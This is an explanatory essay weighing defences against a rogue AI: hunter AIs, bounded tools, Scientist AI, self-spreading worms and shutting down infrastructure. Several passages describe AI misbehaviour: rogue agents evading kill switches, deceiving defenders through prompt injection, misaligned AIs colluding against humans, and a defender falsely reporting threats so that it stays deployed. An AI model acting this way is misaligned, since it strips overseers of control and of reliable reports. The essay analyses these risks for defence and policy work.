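Vermeer, who set out the idea for RAND in November 2025, lists three minimum requirements for a hunter/killer AI. It must be able to hack into new machines, stay there and run its own programs. It must be able to disrupt, contain or eradicate an opponent that adapts and has plenty of computing power. And it must remain under human control or be effectively aligned with people.

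The first requirement worries Vermeer least. People would only send a hunter after an AI that already had such skills, so somebody would know how to produce them. But the other two requirements may be incompatible.

Most ways of controlling an agent take options away from it. A hunter AI that may not copy itself will struggle against an opponent that has copied itself onto ten thousand machines. If it needs each owner's consent to enter a computer, it has to stop when an owner doesn't answer. The rogue AI follows none of these rules. Vermeer considers pairing the hunter with a "guardrail" AI to keep it within limits, but suspects that the guardrails might restrict the hunter too much for it to compete.

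Vermeer classifies the hunter as "tool AI", meaning narrow models with little or no agency, but doubts that a hunter could compete without the independence and agency of its target. A hunter capable of winning might therefore not qualify as tool AI.

Gruetzemacher agrees with Vermeer that an effective hunter AI would probably need as much freedom as its target. This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because Gruetzemacher peer-reviewed Vermeer's paper and makes the point in a single sentence, and neither of them had a working hunter to test.

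The conflict between restricting the second AI and letting it fight effectively is probably a matter of degree, because some restrictions would hinder it much more than others. Requiring a person to approve each command would slow it badly. Forbidding it to touch hospital equipment would make little difference unless the rogue AI was hiding there. But a clever rogue AI would look for such places, so any fixed rule it discovered would give it somewhere to hide.

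Vermeer hopes that the hunter's greater computing power might offset its restrictions, but acknowledges that this works only if capability depends on such resources in practice. More chips would let a restricted hunter search more machines and consider more plans, but would not let it take an action it needs if a rule forbids that action.

The third requirement also allows an alternative. People could let an aligned hunter AI act freely because it would pursue what they intended, so winning would not conflict with staying safe. The proposal would then depend on whether people could build such a system and know that they had.

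### Whether anyone would have a trustworthy AI to send

AISafety.info's *Why can't we just use a friendly AI to stop bad AIs?* gives two conditions for the plan to work. People must learn to align a defensive AI reliably, which they don't currently know how to do, and the defensive AI must keep a strong advantage over any unaligned one.

Commercial incentives strengthen the objection that developers who knew how to build such an AI would already have done so. It would be very valuable in ordinary use, so its developer would be unlikely to hold it back for an emergency. If no such AI is in use when a rogue AI appears, probably nobody knows how to build one.

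Whether one AI going rogue suggests that a second would do the same depends on where the first came from. If a leading developer applied its best methods and the system still went rogue, every system that relies on those methods becomes suspect. The failure is much weaker evidence about what careful developers can do if a careless company skipped known precautions or a criminal stripped the safeguards from an open-weight model. OpenAI deliberately reduced its agents' safeguards before the July break-in, so that incident is poor evidence that its normal safeguards would have failed.

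Even if a trustworthy AI existed, it might be weaker than the rogue one. AISafety.info mentions the "alignment tax", the extra cost or lost performance of making a system safe. If the tax were high, a developer's safe model might be a year behind the rogue one, and even ten times the computing power might not close that gap.

This argument applies to general agents, whose behaviour in a new situation is hard to predict. Security companies have sold trustworthy virus scanners for decades, and a rogue AI would be no reason to think they could no longer make them.

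### Why good AIs might still fail to protect people

In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, Byrnes (2022) argues that even if developers solved the problem, powerful good AIs would still fail in many scenarios. An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a hypothetical AI that could do most of the mental work people do. Byrnes gives four reasons: attack may be easier than defence, people may not trust the good AGIs, the good AGIs may lack resources, and people would need to stop bad AGIs from arising.

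The first reason is that attacking may be easier than defending, however well the defender is built. AISafety.info gives the example of disease, where infecting people may be much easier than curing them. A defending AI as clever as its opponent could still lose.

Trust is harder to deal with. A good defender might correctly conclude that it needed control of a national telephone network within the hour, but a misaligned one might make the same request with the same reasons. Officials who could not tell the two apart would have to refuse both or accept both. Byrnes expects responsible actors to be reluctant to use AGIs aggressively. The developers careful enough to build a good defender may well be the least willing to use it that way.

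Events since 2022 only partly support this. The providers whose safeguards blocked Hugging Face's defenders mistrusted the request, not their own models. Elsewhere, companies have been quick to hand security work to AI. That suggests people might trust a defender too readily in a crisis, which would help if the system were good and do harm if it were bad. But people who let an AI quarantine their own machines might not let it break into everyone else's.

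Byrnes doubts that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would solve these problems, which leaves extreme measures. People could forcibly prevent anyone from creating an AGI, build a massive defence system against all AGIs after an AGI-related catastrophe, or rely on friendly but "non-corrigible" AGIs, which do not let people correct them or switch them off. A non-corrigible defender would not have to wait for officials to trust it, but nobody could fix its goals if they were slightly wrong. This is the extreme case of Vermeer's conflict, because people would give up control and depend on alignment alone. Byrnes thinks people are unlikely to take any of these measures.

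Byrnes also sets a higher standard than an emergency response has to meet. Protecting the world from every bad AGI is much harder than removing one rogue AI, and mainly the larger task requires preventing bad AGIs from arising. But the problems of attack, trust and resources also apply to fighting one rogue AI.

### Turning the defender

A rogue AI might deceive the defending AI or take it over instead of defeating it. The defender works by reading files, logs and running programs, and on a captured machine the rogue AI may have written all of them. Language models sometimes follow instructions hidden in the material they read, an attack known as prompt injection. The July agents' small forgeries give an idea of how a more determined opponent might mislead a defender.

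Gruetzemacher expects the danger to continue after containment. If a contained agent is still running and detects an effort to remove it, it could use the same persuasion or deception that helped it escape. The rogue AI might also capture a machine running the hunter and gain any passwords or unpublished hacking methods the hunter carried.

Deception can work on a narrow tool as well as on a general agent, but the damage depends on what the tool is allowed to do. A log reader fooled by a forgery produces a wrong report, which a person may catch, while an AI hunting the rogue system may respond to a forgery by wiping a power company's servers.

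A more speculative threat is that the AIs might bargain among themselves. Some people hope to play misaligned AIs off against each other, reasoning that AIs with different goals have no more loyalty to one another than to people. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues against this hope and describes several ways the AIs could reach a deal.

Two sufficiently advanced AIs might be able to check whether a promise was sincere by inspecting each other's code, which people cannot do with each other's minds. They could also build a joint successor whose goals were a weighted sum of their own and hand everything over to it. Bayesian Investor's *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) calls this kind of arrangement ideal from the AIs' point of view, with each getting as much control over the future as it could expect to win by fighting.

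Another way for the AIs to cooperate needs no communication. Two very capable AIs may reason alike, so each could predict the other's choice by examining its own. An AI that concluded "I will cooperate if the other one does" could expect the other to conclude the same. People could not join such a deal, because they could not predict the AIs and the AIs could not predict them well enough.

The essay's main argument rests on speed. In its analogy, two rival colonial powers want a tribe's land, and a member of the tribe tries to play them against each other. But the powers meet each other far more often than they meet the tribesman, and they understand each other better. In those meetings they discover the scheme, make each other better offers and divide the land between them. AIs could similarly exchange thousands of offers while a government was still arranging a meeting.

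A rogue AI might be able to offer a defending AI more than people can. Suppose the defender would certainly receive something worth 1, measured by its own goals, for staying loyal. The rogue AI offers it a partnership worth 50 if the two of them win, and a failed betrayal would leave the defender with nothing. Betrayal then has the higher expected value whenever its chance of success is above 2%, so monitoring would have to push the chance below that to make loyalty the better choice.

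Every step of this argument assumes that the defender has long-range goals that people do not share. An aligned defender would refuse the offer of a share of the future, and a narrow tool has no long-range goals for the offer to serve. A model that cheats on tests because training rewarded high scores might not have such goals either. The agents in the July attack did coordinate without any person telling them to, but they came from one developer and were working on similar tasks. Their behaviour is evidence that agents can organise themselves, but only weak evidence about whether rivals would become allies.

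A reader's reply to the essay describes a more hopeful outcome. If misaligned AIs have roughly random goals, they conflict with each other as much as with people, while partly aligned AIs share some human goals and so have a natural basis for cooperating. The misaligned AIs might still ally against humanity, as the Axis powers allied in the Second World War, but humanity would have allies too. Which outcome is more likely depends on how common and how strong partly aligned AIs would be. The inspection argument also has a weakness, since a method that let one AI verify another's honesty might be useful to people as well.

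*Won't AIs need the rule of law?* anticipates that last point. The page is part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think that building superhuman AI would probably cause human extinction. They argue that even if the AIs invited people to help choose a design, people would lack the skill to tell a trustworthy one from one that would cheat them.

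### Using AIs to police AIs

Yudkowsky and Soares reject the broader strategy too. *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, from If Anyone Builds It, compares it to a few children governing a city of sociopaths. Factions of sociopaths fight one another for a while, and the children reward informers from a chest of treasure, but this lasts only until the sociopaths can take the chest.

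Yudkowsky and Soares's practical objection is that an AI monitor must be both clever enough to see through the tricks of the AI it watches and limited enough that people need not fear it. They doubt that adding more AIs solves this, and suspect that complicated schemes mostly make the point of failure harder to see. They argue that if people can't get one AI to do good work, more AIs are unlikely to help.

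That last step is too strong. If one monitor misses 10% of attacks, adding a second whose mistakes are unrelated would cut the share that both miss to 1%, while adding an identical one would leave it at 10%. More AIs can therefore help a good deal if they fail in different ways, so experiments on defects that models share are very important. For some jobs, such as reading logs, an AI can probably also be capable enough to do the work without being dangerous. This becomes harder as the rogue AI gets better at hiding, and it may be impossible for an AI that has to hunt the rogue one.

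The comparison also has the children policing a city where everyone is a sociopath. If most AIs were merely unreliable, policing them would be more like managing a workforce with some dishonest employees. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the worse case because their argument concerns AIs much smarter than people.

They also argue that when misaligned AIs are helping people solve alignment, the most dangerous moment comes just before success, because success would end the AIs' last chance to take control. A hunt for a rogue AI might have a similar moment. A misaligned defender would have its widest access just before it won, and people would have reason to take that access away afterward.

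### Ending the deployment

It would be hard to know when the hunt was over, because a quiet network could mean that the rogue AI was gone or that it was waiting. Gruetzemacher expects that a rogue AI surviving in a contained world would probably stay hidden, and that people would be strongly tempted to turn everything back on.

Repeated searches would help only if they had different blind spots. Suppose people believe there is a 10% chance that a copy has survived, and they run a search that would find it 80% of the time. If the search finds nothing, the chance falls to about 2.2%. A second search that looks in different ways would lower it to about 0.4%, but any number of searches with the same blind spots as the first would leave it at 2.2%. If the hunter does all the searching, its searches are likely to share the same blind spots.

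The second AI's operators would also have to rely on its reports of whether it had succeeded. If it were misaligned and gained from staying deployed, it could report traces of a rogue AI that no longer existed. Checking those reports would require people, or another system, able to inspect the same machines without relying on the second AI.

Switching the hunter off would also be difficult. Vermeer worries that a rogue AI could find and use a kill switch in digital vermin, and the same could happen with a hunter. Making the hunter accept only stop commands that carry a digital signature would partly address this, because the rogue AI would have to steal a secret key instead of merely finding the switch. Each copy of the hunter could also be made to expire unless people renew it, but the rogue AI could try to block the renewals, and a hunter able to rewrite its own code might remove the expiry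 date. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), AI companies are already building emergency brakes for dangerous systems, but researchers do not yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them. A hunter trained to survive on hostile machines would closely resemble such a system.

If the switch failed, people would have to find and remove every copy of the hunter from machines all over the world, the same job they had sent it to do, and the hunter would be skilled enough to have just beaten the rogue AI. Vermeer lists "becoming a secondary problem" among the risks of AI tools, and told Vox (*How to kill a rogue AI*, 2026) that people propose "wild options" without considering whether they could be done.

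How hard it would be to withdraw the defender depends largely on where it runs. A defender that runs in a few data centres and searches other machines over the network leaves far fewer copies than one that runs on every machine it searches, and people could stop it by cutting the power to those data centres. It could still have created accounts or weakened security on the machines it visited, and it would be useless wherever containment had cut the network. For anyone worried about withdrawal, the data-centre design is clearly better, even if it defeats the rogue AI more slowly.

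### Who would hold the power afterwards

Even if a defending AI behaved perfectly, governments would have good reason to keep it running because dormant copies of the rogue AI might remain. It would also have access to an enormous number of computers. According to AISafety.info, several defensive AIs that coordinated could become what the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks calls an "AI Leviathan", after the all-powerful sovereign in Thomas Hobbes's book. Such a force might permanently stop misaligned AI from causing ruin, but nobody could challenge it, and the concentration of power would itself be a danger.

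The second AI's owner might be a greater worry than the AI itself. *Could a company overpower nations*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that just as police need cars to catch criminals in cars, people will increasingly need AI to find flaws in software, detect fraud and filter propaganda. The company with the leading AI could gain unprecedented power as a result, it argues. A rogue AI would speed this up. A government might have to ask the one company with a strong enough model to enter its networks, and would then depend on that company to tell it when the danger had passed.

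This objection applies even if the AI is not misaligned. A hunter that obeyed its owner exactly would give the owner more power than one that sometimes refused, so making the AI more obedient would not remove the problem. Limits on the owner might remove it, such as a rule that several governments must sign each renewal of the hunter's authority. Governments would need to agree on that rule before the emergency, since the company would have little reason to accept it afterwards.

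### What defenders can choose

Supporters of using AI for defence reasonably reply that people can decide how to train a defender, which machines it may enter and how long it may run, whereas nobody designs a rogue AI to be a good opponent. People can also run many copies of the defender and discard any that misbehave. The defender might even practise against the rogue model on an isolated network, if the rogue model's developer still has the weights.

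Limiting a defender's access helps more than choosing how it is trained, because most of the dangers above shrink when it has fewer credentials and runs as fewer copies. Training is harder to make safe, because a hunter must learn to break into computers, stay there unnoticed and outwit an opponent that is trying to remove it. Those skills overlap heavily with the ones that would let an AI escape human control. The hunter's developers would also have to remove the safeguards that make commercial models refuse to attack real systems. The test that led to the Hugging Face break-in combined strong hacking ability, reduced safeguards and a goal that was hard to reach by permitted means. Using an AI as a hunter would deliberately combine all three again, outside a test.

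The other reply is that a flawed helper may still be better than defeat. If people were about to lose everything, even a defender with a large chance of turning on them could be worth the risk. That is hard to dispute, but it holds only when defeat really is close and nothing safer would work. Officials in the middle of an attack might wrongly believe they were in that position, and weighing that mistake against the danger of waiting is a separate problem. A failed defender could also leave people worse off, if it changed sides or if they had given it computers they needed for something else.

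Even so, Vermeer thinks AI tools are relatively more likely to work than the paper's two alternatives, shutting down the Internet and destroying electronics with high-altitude nuclear explosions. That ranking covers AI tools as a group, which Vermeer calls highly speculative, and doesn't show how well a hunter AI would perform with the freedom its job seems to require.

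## The case that narrow or bounded AI tools are enough

A bounded AI is a system that people deliberately limit in its skills, freedom to act, access or running time. A hunter/killer AI would be dangerous mainly because of the freedom and access it would need, and supporters of bounded AI would withhold both. No single bounded tool could defeat a capable rogue AI, but supporters argue that many of them, working with people, could find it, block its routes and clean up after it.

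### Four ways to bound a system

Bounding can work because an AI needs several things at once to be dangerous. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025) describes three: intelligence, affordances (the actions open to a system), and goal-directedness (a preference for some outcomes over others). The paper argues that removing any one would prevent most kinds of loss of control. For example, a person with locked-in syndrome may be very intelligent but can do little because they can barely move.

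Developers can limit a tool's skills by training it on a narrow set of data, or by training a small model to copy a general one on a single task. A tool that only classifies network traffic can't write malicious code or manipulate an official. But it also can't interpret an attack unlike those in its training data. And some jobs require dangerous knowledge. Repairing security flaws, for example, involves knowing how an attacker would use them.

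A tool that only gives advice can be as clever as its developers can make it, because it has no freedom to act. A person or a simple program carries out the advice, which takes time.

Operators can limit a tool's access, for example by giving it a read-only copy of some logs and no passwords. The tool then can't follow an intruder onto another machine or check whether the logs are accurate.

The operators can also limit how long the tool runs by starting a fresh copy for each job and deleting it afterwards. A copy that lasts ten minutes has little chance to carry out a long plan. But an intruder that moves slowly would benefit, because the copy can't connect a strange login in March with a strange file in June unless somebody keeps the records and gives it both.

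Limits on access and running time are the easiest to trust, because ordinary software enforces them from outside the model. A limit on skills depends on what the model has learned, which is much harder to check.

### A response by bounded tools and people

Suppose a rogue AI has entered the network of a hospital group with 2,000 computers and is copying its weights to machines elsewhere. A monitoring model reads all ten million log entries the network produces each day. Even if it wrongly flags only one entry in 100,000, it raises 100 false alarms a day, which would take a person almost 17 hours to check at ten minutes each. So a second model groups related alarms and ranks them, much as Hugging Face's system did. Neither model can change anything on the network, so a person looks at the top of the list and decides whether to disconnect a machine.

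The responders next need to trace copies of the stolen weights. A simple program can calculate a "fingerprint" of each file on every machine, a short number that changes if anyone alters a single bit, and compare it with the fingerprint of the weights. A clever opponent would defeat this by altering, encrypting or splitting the file. The responders therefore also need a model that reads connection records and lists which machines the intruder contacted, which passwords it used there, and which AI chips are busy for no known reason. This model needs wide, read-only access.

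Meanwhile, a coding model writes a repair for the flaw that let the rogue AI in. It works on a copy of the software and has no connection to the hospitals' live machines. A separate program tests whether the old attack still works and whether the software still does its job. A person then reviews the change, and the hospitals' usual update system installs it. A faulty or malicious repair would have to get past both the tests and the reviewer.

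Checking that a machine is clean hardly needs AI. A compromised computer can report false information about itself, so the responders start it from a trusted disk and compare the fingerprint of each program with a list of approved ones. This doesn't work for patient records and other files that change legitimately, but a model could search those for hidden code. Wiping the machine and reinstalling everything is safer, if the hospital has good backups.

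People connect the tools at each stage, and a large part of the appeal is that most of what they approve is easy to check. A responder can see that an attack has stopped working without knowing whether the coding model is trustworthy, although a hidden flaw elsewhere in the repair would be harder to spot.

### Scientist AI, which estimates and does not act

The log readers in that example could be ordinary models. But a capable opponent might disguise its actions so well that only a very capable model could recognise them, and such a model might itself be dangerous. Bengio and colleagues propose separating understanding from action. Their Scientist AI would be as intelligent as possible but would have no goals in the world and could only estimate probabilities.

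The design has two parts. A world model generates theories that explain the available observations and weights them by how simple they are and how well they fit. An inference machine then takes a question and a possible answer, and returns the probability that the answer is right by combining the theories' predictions, giving more weight to the more probable theories.

Suppose a hospital server sent out a lot of data last night, and the responders want to know how likely it is to contact an unknown machine in the next hour. There is a 90% probability that the server was making a backup, in which case the chance of contact is 1%. There is a 10% probability that a rogue AI is copying itself, in which case the chance is 80%. The combined estimate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 80%, or 8.9%. If the responders have decided to block any connection with more than a 5% chance of harm, they block this one. A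 system that considered only the most likely theory would have estimated 1% and allowed the connection.

Scientist AI would also not assume that records are accurate. Today's language models learn from what people wrote, true or not. Bengio and colleagues want Scientist AI to treat "someone wrote X" and "X is true" as separate statements, since X being true is only one possible reason someone wrote it. It would take a log entry reading "backup completed" as evidence that something wrote those words, not as proof that the backup finished. This might help it cope better with forgeries like the ones METR found in the July transcripts.

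The main defensive use would be as a guardrail that checks an agent's proposed actions and refuses any whose estimated chance of harm is too high. Because a neural network can only approximate the correct probabilities, Bengio and colleagues would set a stricter limit where the estimate is uncertain. They expect more computing power to make the estimates more accurate and so the system safer, whereas current systems tend to become more prone to deception as developers scale them up.

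The guardrail, however, can check only the defenders' own agents and the traffic that passes through machines the defenders control, so it can't check what a rogue AI does on a stolen server in another country.

Bengio and colleagues also concede that the guardrail must be at least as capable as the AI it guards, or that AI may find a way around it. So Scientist AI supports the claim that a defender needn't act, but not the claim that a weak defender is enough. They acknowledge too that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking what someone pursuing a goal would do next, carrying out the answer and feeding back the result. Incident responders would be tempted to use it this way. The loop is slow while a person makes each decision, but automating that person's part to save time would create the kind of agent they wanted to avoid.

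The complete design would also require a new training method. The 2025 paper is a research plan, and its short-term version adapts an existing leading model into a guardrail. If an emergency came soon, people would probably use the adapted version, which could inherit faults from the original model.

### Drexler's many services

The engineer Eric Drexler reached a similar conclusion for different reasons. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argued that people could get the benefits of very advanced AI from a large collection of AI services, including services that develop new services, without needing a single general agent. Each service delivers bounded results for a specific task, using bounded resources in bounded time, according to the definition as summarised by Lee (2021) in *Implications of the Comprehensive AI Services Framework on AI Safety Research*. Agents would still exist,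 but they would be products of the system and not its centre, as Drexler put it in a talk published as EA Global's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018).

A service in this sense can know a great deal. Drexler's standard example is machine translation, which improves when the system knows more about the world, though its task is still to translate a text. This combination of broad knowledge and a narrow task suits defence, because a service that writes repairs could learn from every published attack and still do only that task.

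Drexler considers collusion between the services against their users fragile and easy to disrupt. In the hospital example, a repair writer that wanted to plant a back door would need every checker to stay silent. It would have no easy way to arrange this if it didn't know which checkers would read its work, if the checkers came from different developers and started each job with no memory, and if their training rewarded them for reporting faults. Drexler has since developed the idea into "open agencies", in which AI systems take different roles, such as proposing plans and criticising them, and people guide the whole process.

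The July break-in is a reason not to assume that AI systems are easy to keep separate. OpenAI meant its agents to work alone, but they found a way to message each other. This doesn't refute Drexler, because those agents had many of the features he would remove. They were general-purpose, ran for a long time and were all trying to solve similar problems. But it does mean that collusion is "readily avoided" only if operators have found and closed the hidden channels. Bengio and colleagues also think narrow AIs could collude.

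Critics of the services model also argue that a collection of narrow services may lack whatever makes general intelligence effective against a clever opponent, and that any service clever enough to supply it may itself pose the whole alignment problem. Drexler would answer that intelligence is separate from freedom to act, so a brilliant planner may be safe if it only produces plans for others to examine. This seems right for repairs, which people can test. It is less convincing for a plan to fight a rogue AI, because nobody can test the plan before using it and a subtly bad one may look much like a good one.

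### Digital vermin

Both designs keep the defender on machines that its operators control. Vermeer's digital vermin would instead follow the rogue AI onto other machines and use up their processing power. Vermeer adapted the idea from a RAND colleague, Edward Geist, who imagined digital organisms that escape from a simulation and run wild on real computers. Vermeer compares the world's computers to an ecosystem, the rogue AI to an invasive species, and the vermin to a pest that people release to compete with it for food. Some criminals already do something similar when they secretly mine cryptocurrency on other people's computers, except that the vermin's calculations would be useless.

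If a chip divides its time equally among programs, nine vermin programs running beside one rogue program would leave the rogue AI a tenth of the chip. In the earlier example, a rogue AI holding 440,000 H100-equivalents would have the use of about 44,000. This best case assumes that the vermin reach every machine and that the rogue AI doesn't delete them. Vermeer notes a further assumption, that the rogue AI has not secured its machines against them. Programs also commonly reserve an AI chip's memory in advance, so a rogue AI that arrived first could leave the vermin no room.

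The owner's work would slow down as much as the rogue AI's. If a hospital's server were only partly compromised, the defense could still take up nine-tenths of its capacity.

Vermeer counts the vermin as "tool AI", but they fit the description poorly. Their skills are narrow in the sense that they don't need to reason or hold a conversation, but they are bounded only in that their calculations are useless. They must be good at breaking into computers and rewrite themselves to survive, and nothing necessarily limits where they go or how long they run.

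### What earlier self-spreading defenders did

People have released self-spreading programs against other self-spreading programs several times. The first case began in 1971, when Bob Thomas, a programmer at the American company BBN, wrote Creeper, an experimental program that moved between computers on the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, and displayed a message daring people to catch it. His colleague Ray Tomlinson made a version that copied itself, then wrote Reaper, which travelled through the same network and deleted it. Reaper worked, but the network had only a few dozen computers, their operators knew one another, and Creeper did nothing to defend itself.

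The Welchia worm, also called Nachi, is an example from a larger network. On August 11, 2003, a worm called Blaster began spreading through a flaw in Windows. Microsoft had released a repair in July, but many people had not installed it. Welchia appeared a week later. It entered computers through the same flaw, deleted Blaster, tried to download Microsoft's repair and restarted the computer. Its unknown author had programmed it to remove itself in 2004.

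It nevertheless severely disrupted many of the networks it entered. To find new machines, each copy sent out streams of small test messages, which together clogged the networks. Welchia disrupted Air Canada's check-in system, and reportedly used up about three-quarters of the capacity of the US Navy and Marine Corps' internal network. In September it got into the State Department, whose system for checking visa applicants went down for about nine hours. It also infected cash machines at two banks. The program did most of what its author apparently intended. The damage came from its search for new machines, and any program that looks for targets across other people's machines has to search somehow.

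Hajime, which researchers discovered in October 2016, was gentler. It competed with Mirai, malicious software that took over cameras, routers and other household devices by trying factory-set passwords, then used them to flood websites with traffic. Hajime got in the same way, closed the network ports that Mirai used, and periodically displayed a message that began "Just a white hat, securing some systems." By April 2017 the security company Kaspersky estimated that it controlled almost 300,000 devices. Researchers found no code in it for attacking anyone.

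But Hajime didn't repair the devices. Restarting one removed the protection, and then whichever of Hajime and Mirai reached it first would infect it again. Hajime's author, who has never come forward, had so far behaved well but could have sent new instructions to all the devices at any time.

These precedents are evidence that simple programs can displace other simple programs, and that skill need not be the hard part. They provide little evidence about an opponent that studies its attacker and adapts, because Creeper, Blaster and Mirai did not do that by themselves. Their human authors could release new versions, but the copies already running changed little. A rogue AI could rewrite its copies within hours.

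They also suggest that narrow skills are a poor safeguard when a program has unlimited access. Microsoft's Malicious Software Removal Tool, first released in January 2005, works within much tighter limits. Windows downloads it through the normal update system, and it scans for specific kinds of malicious software, removes what it finds and stops. It cannot reach a machine whose owner has turned updates off, and it cannot recognise threats that Microsoft has not programmed it to detect. But it doesn't flood networks, and nobody has to track it down and remove it afterwards.

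### Limits that hold against any intelligence

Bounded tools would have an easier job if some defences held however clever the opponent was. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, a 2025 RAND report, Vermeer and Heitzenrater argue that even a superintelligent AI would have to obey the laws of physics, information theory and computation, and they propose building defences on those limits. Security engineers already combine basic building blocks with known properties into procedures, and state precisely what an attacker can do. Vermeer and Heitzenrater want them to do the same for an extremely capable AI.

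They illustrate this with two people, Alice and Bob, who want to exchange a message that an AI called AIvan is trying to read. When AIvan learns to find keys stored on a computer, Alice and Bob move the keys offline. They then shield their equipment so that no radio signals leak out, and adopt encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. If AIvan might discover new physics, they use a one-time pad.

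A one-time pad is a random key as long as the message. Suppose the message is four bits long. Alice flips each bit of the message where the key has a 1 and leaves it alone where the key has a 0. If AIvan intercepts the result, each of the 16 possible keys would turn it into a different one of the 16 possible messages. Since every key was equally likely, AIvan learns nothing from the intercepted bits about which message is right, however intelligent it is. But Alice and Bob have to safely deliver a new key as long as everything they send, and never use it twice.

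Sealed random codes are too clumsy for a hospital's daily communications but practical for rare, short and vital orders. A government could give a power station a sealed random code of 128 bits that authorises a shutdown. An attacker who tried a billion billion codes a second would need about ten trillion years to try them all, and no insight would shorten the search.

An attacker would therefore look for the code or a person who holds it. Vermeer and Heitzenrater treat persuasion as a real but uncertain route that also risks exposure. They suggest requiring several people to agree, or giving each person only part of a secret. If a rogue AI had a 20% chance of persuading any one official, it would have a 0.8% chance of persuading three, provided the attempts were independent, and each refusal could raise the alarm. But the attempts might not be independent, since a forged intelligence report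 that fools one official may well fool the others. Gruetzemacher builds on this work and says the aim is to leave a rogue AI with only unreliable methods. One of his examples is robots with a hardware check that stops them working unless a human-controlled system regularly renews their permission.

Unlike the one-time pad, most everyday encryption is secure only if certain mathematical problems are hard to solve, which nobody has proved. *10 quick takes about AGI*, an online essay, raises the related objection that results about computational difficulty give no practical information about the limits of AI. These results mainly describe methods that must solve every instance of a problem, however large, while an attacker needs to solve only the one it faces. Delivery companies, for example, plan good routes every day even though finding the best route is a hard problem in general.

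In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described how researchers used an AI model to weaken HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and to find a new attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither result affected systems in use. The HAWK attack ran in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, according to the cryptography blog post *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), so anyone could confirm it by running the code. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had found mathematical weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses don't affect the official US post-quantum standards, and both companies plan to move their systems to newer cryptography by mid-2027, several years sooner than they had previously planned.

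Vermeer and Heitzenrater's argument still holds despite this, since they advised adding layers and assuming that some would fail. But defenders have to distinguish limits that follow from information theory or physics from those that only reflect what mathematicians have so far been unable to do. The fingerprints in the hospital example rely on the second kind.

Physical limits fail too when people work around them. The control systems of Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz were not connected to the internet, but the Stuxnet worm still reached them, probably on USB drives. Vermeer and Heitzenrater want defences that force the attacker to use more time, energy and computing power and that make detection more likely, though they don't promise perfect protection. Applying such defences widely would take years, so starting during an attack would help little.

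### Where bounded tools run out

An adaptive opponent can learn what a narrow tool looks for and avoid it. In the hospital example, the monitor may have learned to flag large transfers. The rogue AI could split its 400 gigabytes among the 2,000 computers, so each sends only 200 megabytes. Spread over a day, that is about 2.3 kilobytes a second, far less than a video call uses. Somebody has to notice the trick, explain it and change the monitor, and by then the opponent may have found another. A tool that could anticipate new tricks would no longer be very narrow.

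The people who connect the tools are also slow, but how much this matters depends on how fast the rogue AI spreads. Suppose each copy starts a new one every four hours. If responders remove each copy after three hours on average, it leaves 0.75 successors, and 100 copies shrink to about six after ten generations. If removal takes six hours, each copy leaves 1.5 successors, and the 100 become more than 5,700. Responders can therefore be slower than the AI at some steps and still reduce the number of copies, as long as they remove copies faster than the copies replace themselves. Repairs help by making each new copy harder to start.

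Removing a rogue AI's copies takes longer as their number grows. Ten analysts who spend ten minutes on each machine can deal with 100 machines in under two hours, but 10,000 machines would take them about a week of working around the clock. A team that would beat a small outbreak would therefore lose to a large one of the same kind, unless it let its tools remove copies without asking for approval.

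Linking the tools directly would solve that, but the linked tools could then behave as though they had a goal nobody gave them. Suppose the monitor's alarms start the tracing tool, whose results start the repair and removal tools, whose changes then appear in the logs that the monitor reads. If operators tune this loop to reduce alarms, it will behave as though that were its goal. It might disconnect the hospital's doctors or switch off logging if that were the quickest way to get fewer alarms. Drexler's 2019 report acknowledges that the conditions for avoiding such agent-like behaviour need further study. Keeping a person at one link, most usefully just before anything changes on a live machine, would limit the damage but bring back much of the delay.

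*Option control*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, examines a more general objection, that only a superintelligent agent could stop another one from gaining decisive power. If that is true, no collection of bounded tools would be enough against such an opponent. The alternative is to ensure that an AI never has an option with a real chance of leading to takeover, so that its motives would no longer matter for preventing one. Physical switches, random codes and repaired software all remove options. But nobody can list every option open to a system much cleverer than they are, and missing one could make the list worthless.

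How well bounded tools would work depends on the opponent. They are well suited to Gruetzemacher's "nuisance rogue", and to a capable system that has only just escaped, because the owners of the computers it runs on can still find it and cut it off. Against a swarm of modestly skilled agents spread over many countries, the tools could probably keep the agents off networks whose owners cooperate, because many copies of a tool can split the work of checking machines for known signs of the agents. But they could not reach machines whose owners refused to cooperate or never heard about the problem, and they might miss weights that were hidden and not running.

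Bounded tools would probably fail against a rogue AI that was highly capable and entrenched. It could invent attacks faster than people could update the tools, and it could deceive or threaten the people operating them. The tools could still protect particular places, such as a power station with a physical switch, even if the rest of the network was lost.

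## The case for cutting off power, chips and networks instead

A rogue AI that could outwit every bounded tool would still run on chips, which stop without electricity. Some planners would therefore attack the equipment it depends on first and deal with the AI itself afterwards. Shutting down servers doesn't require a defending AI, whose own goals might conflict with people's. If cutting off equipment were enough, nobody would have to choose between a defending AI that is too weak to win and one that is too dangerous to trust.

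### What a rogue AI depends on

Gruetzemacher lists five kinds of infrastructure that an advanced AI would need to operate around the world: data centres, networks, autonomous robots, production facilities, and power generation and distribution. The order is roughly from the least to the most harmful for people to lose. The AI would need all five to operate globally, but some of them could be enough to keep it running in one region.

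Gruetzemacher then sorts responses into three classes, according to how much of this infrastructure people would have to restrict.

| Class | What people would shut down | Cost to people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most one facility, such as a data centre | Mostly limited to the facility's owner and customers |
| 1 | Cloud regions, parts of the network, robots | Economic damage and, if it lasts for days, broken supply chains |
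| 2 | Power and production over wide areas | Loss of medical care, food and water, probably affecting billions |

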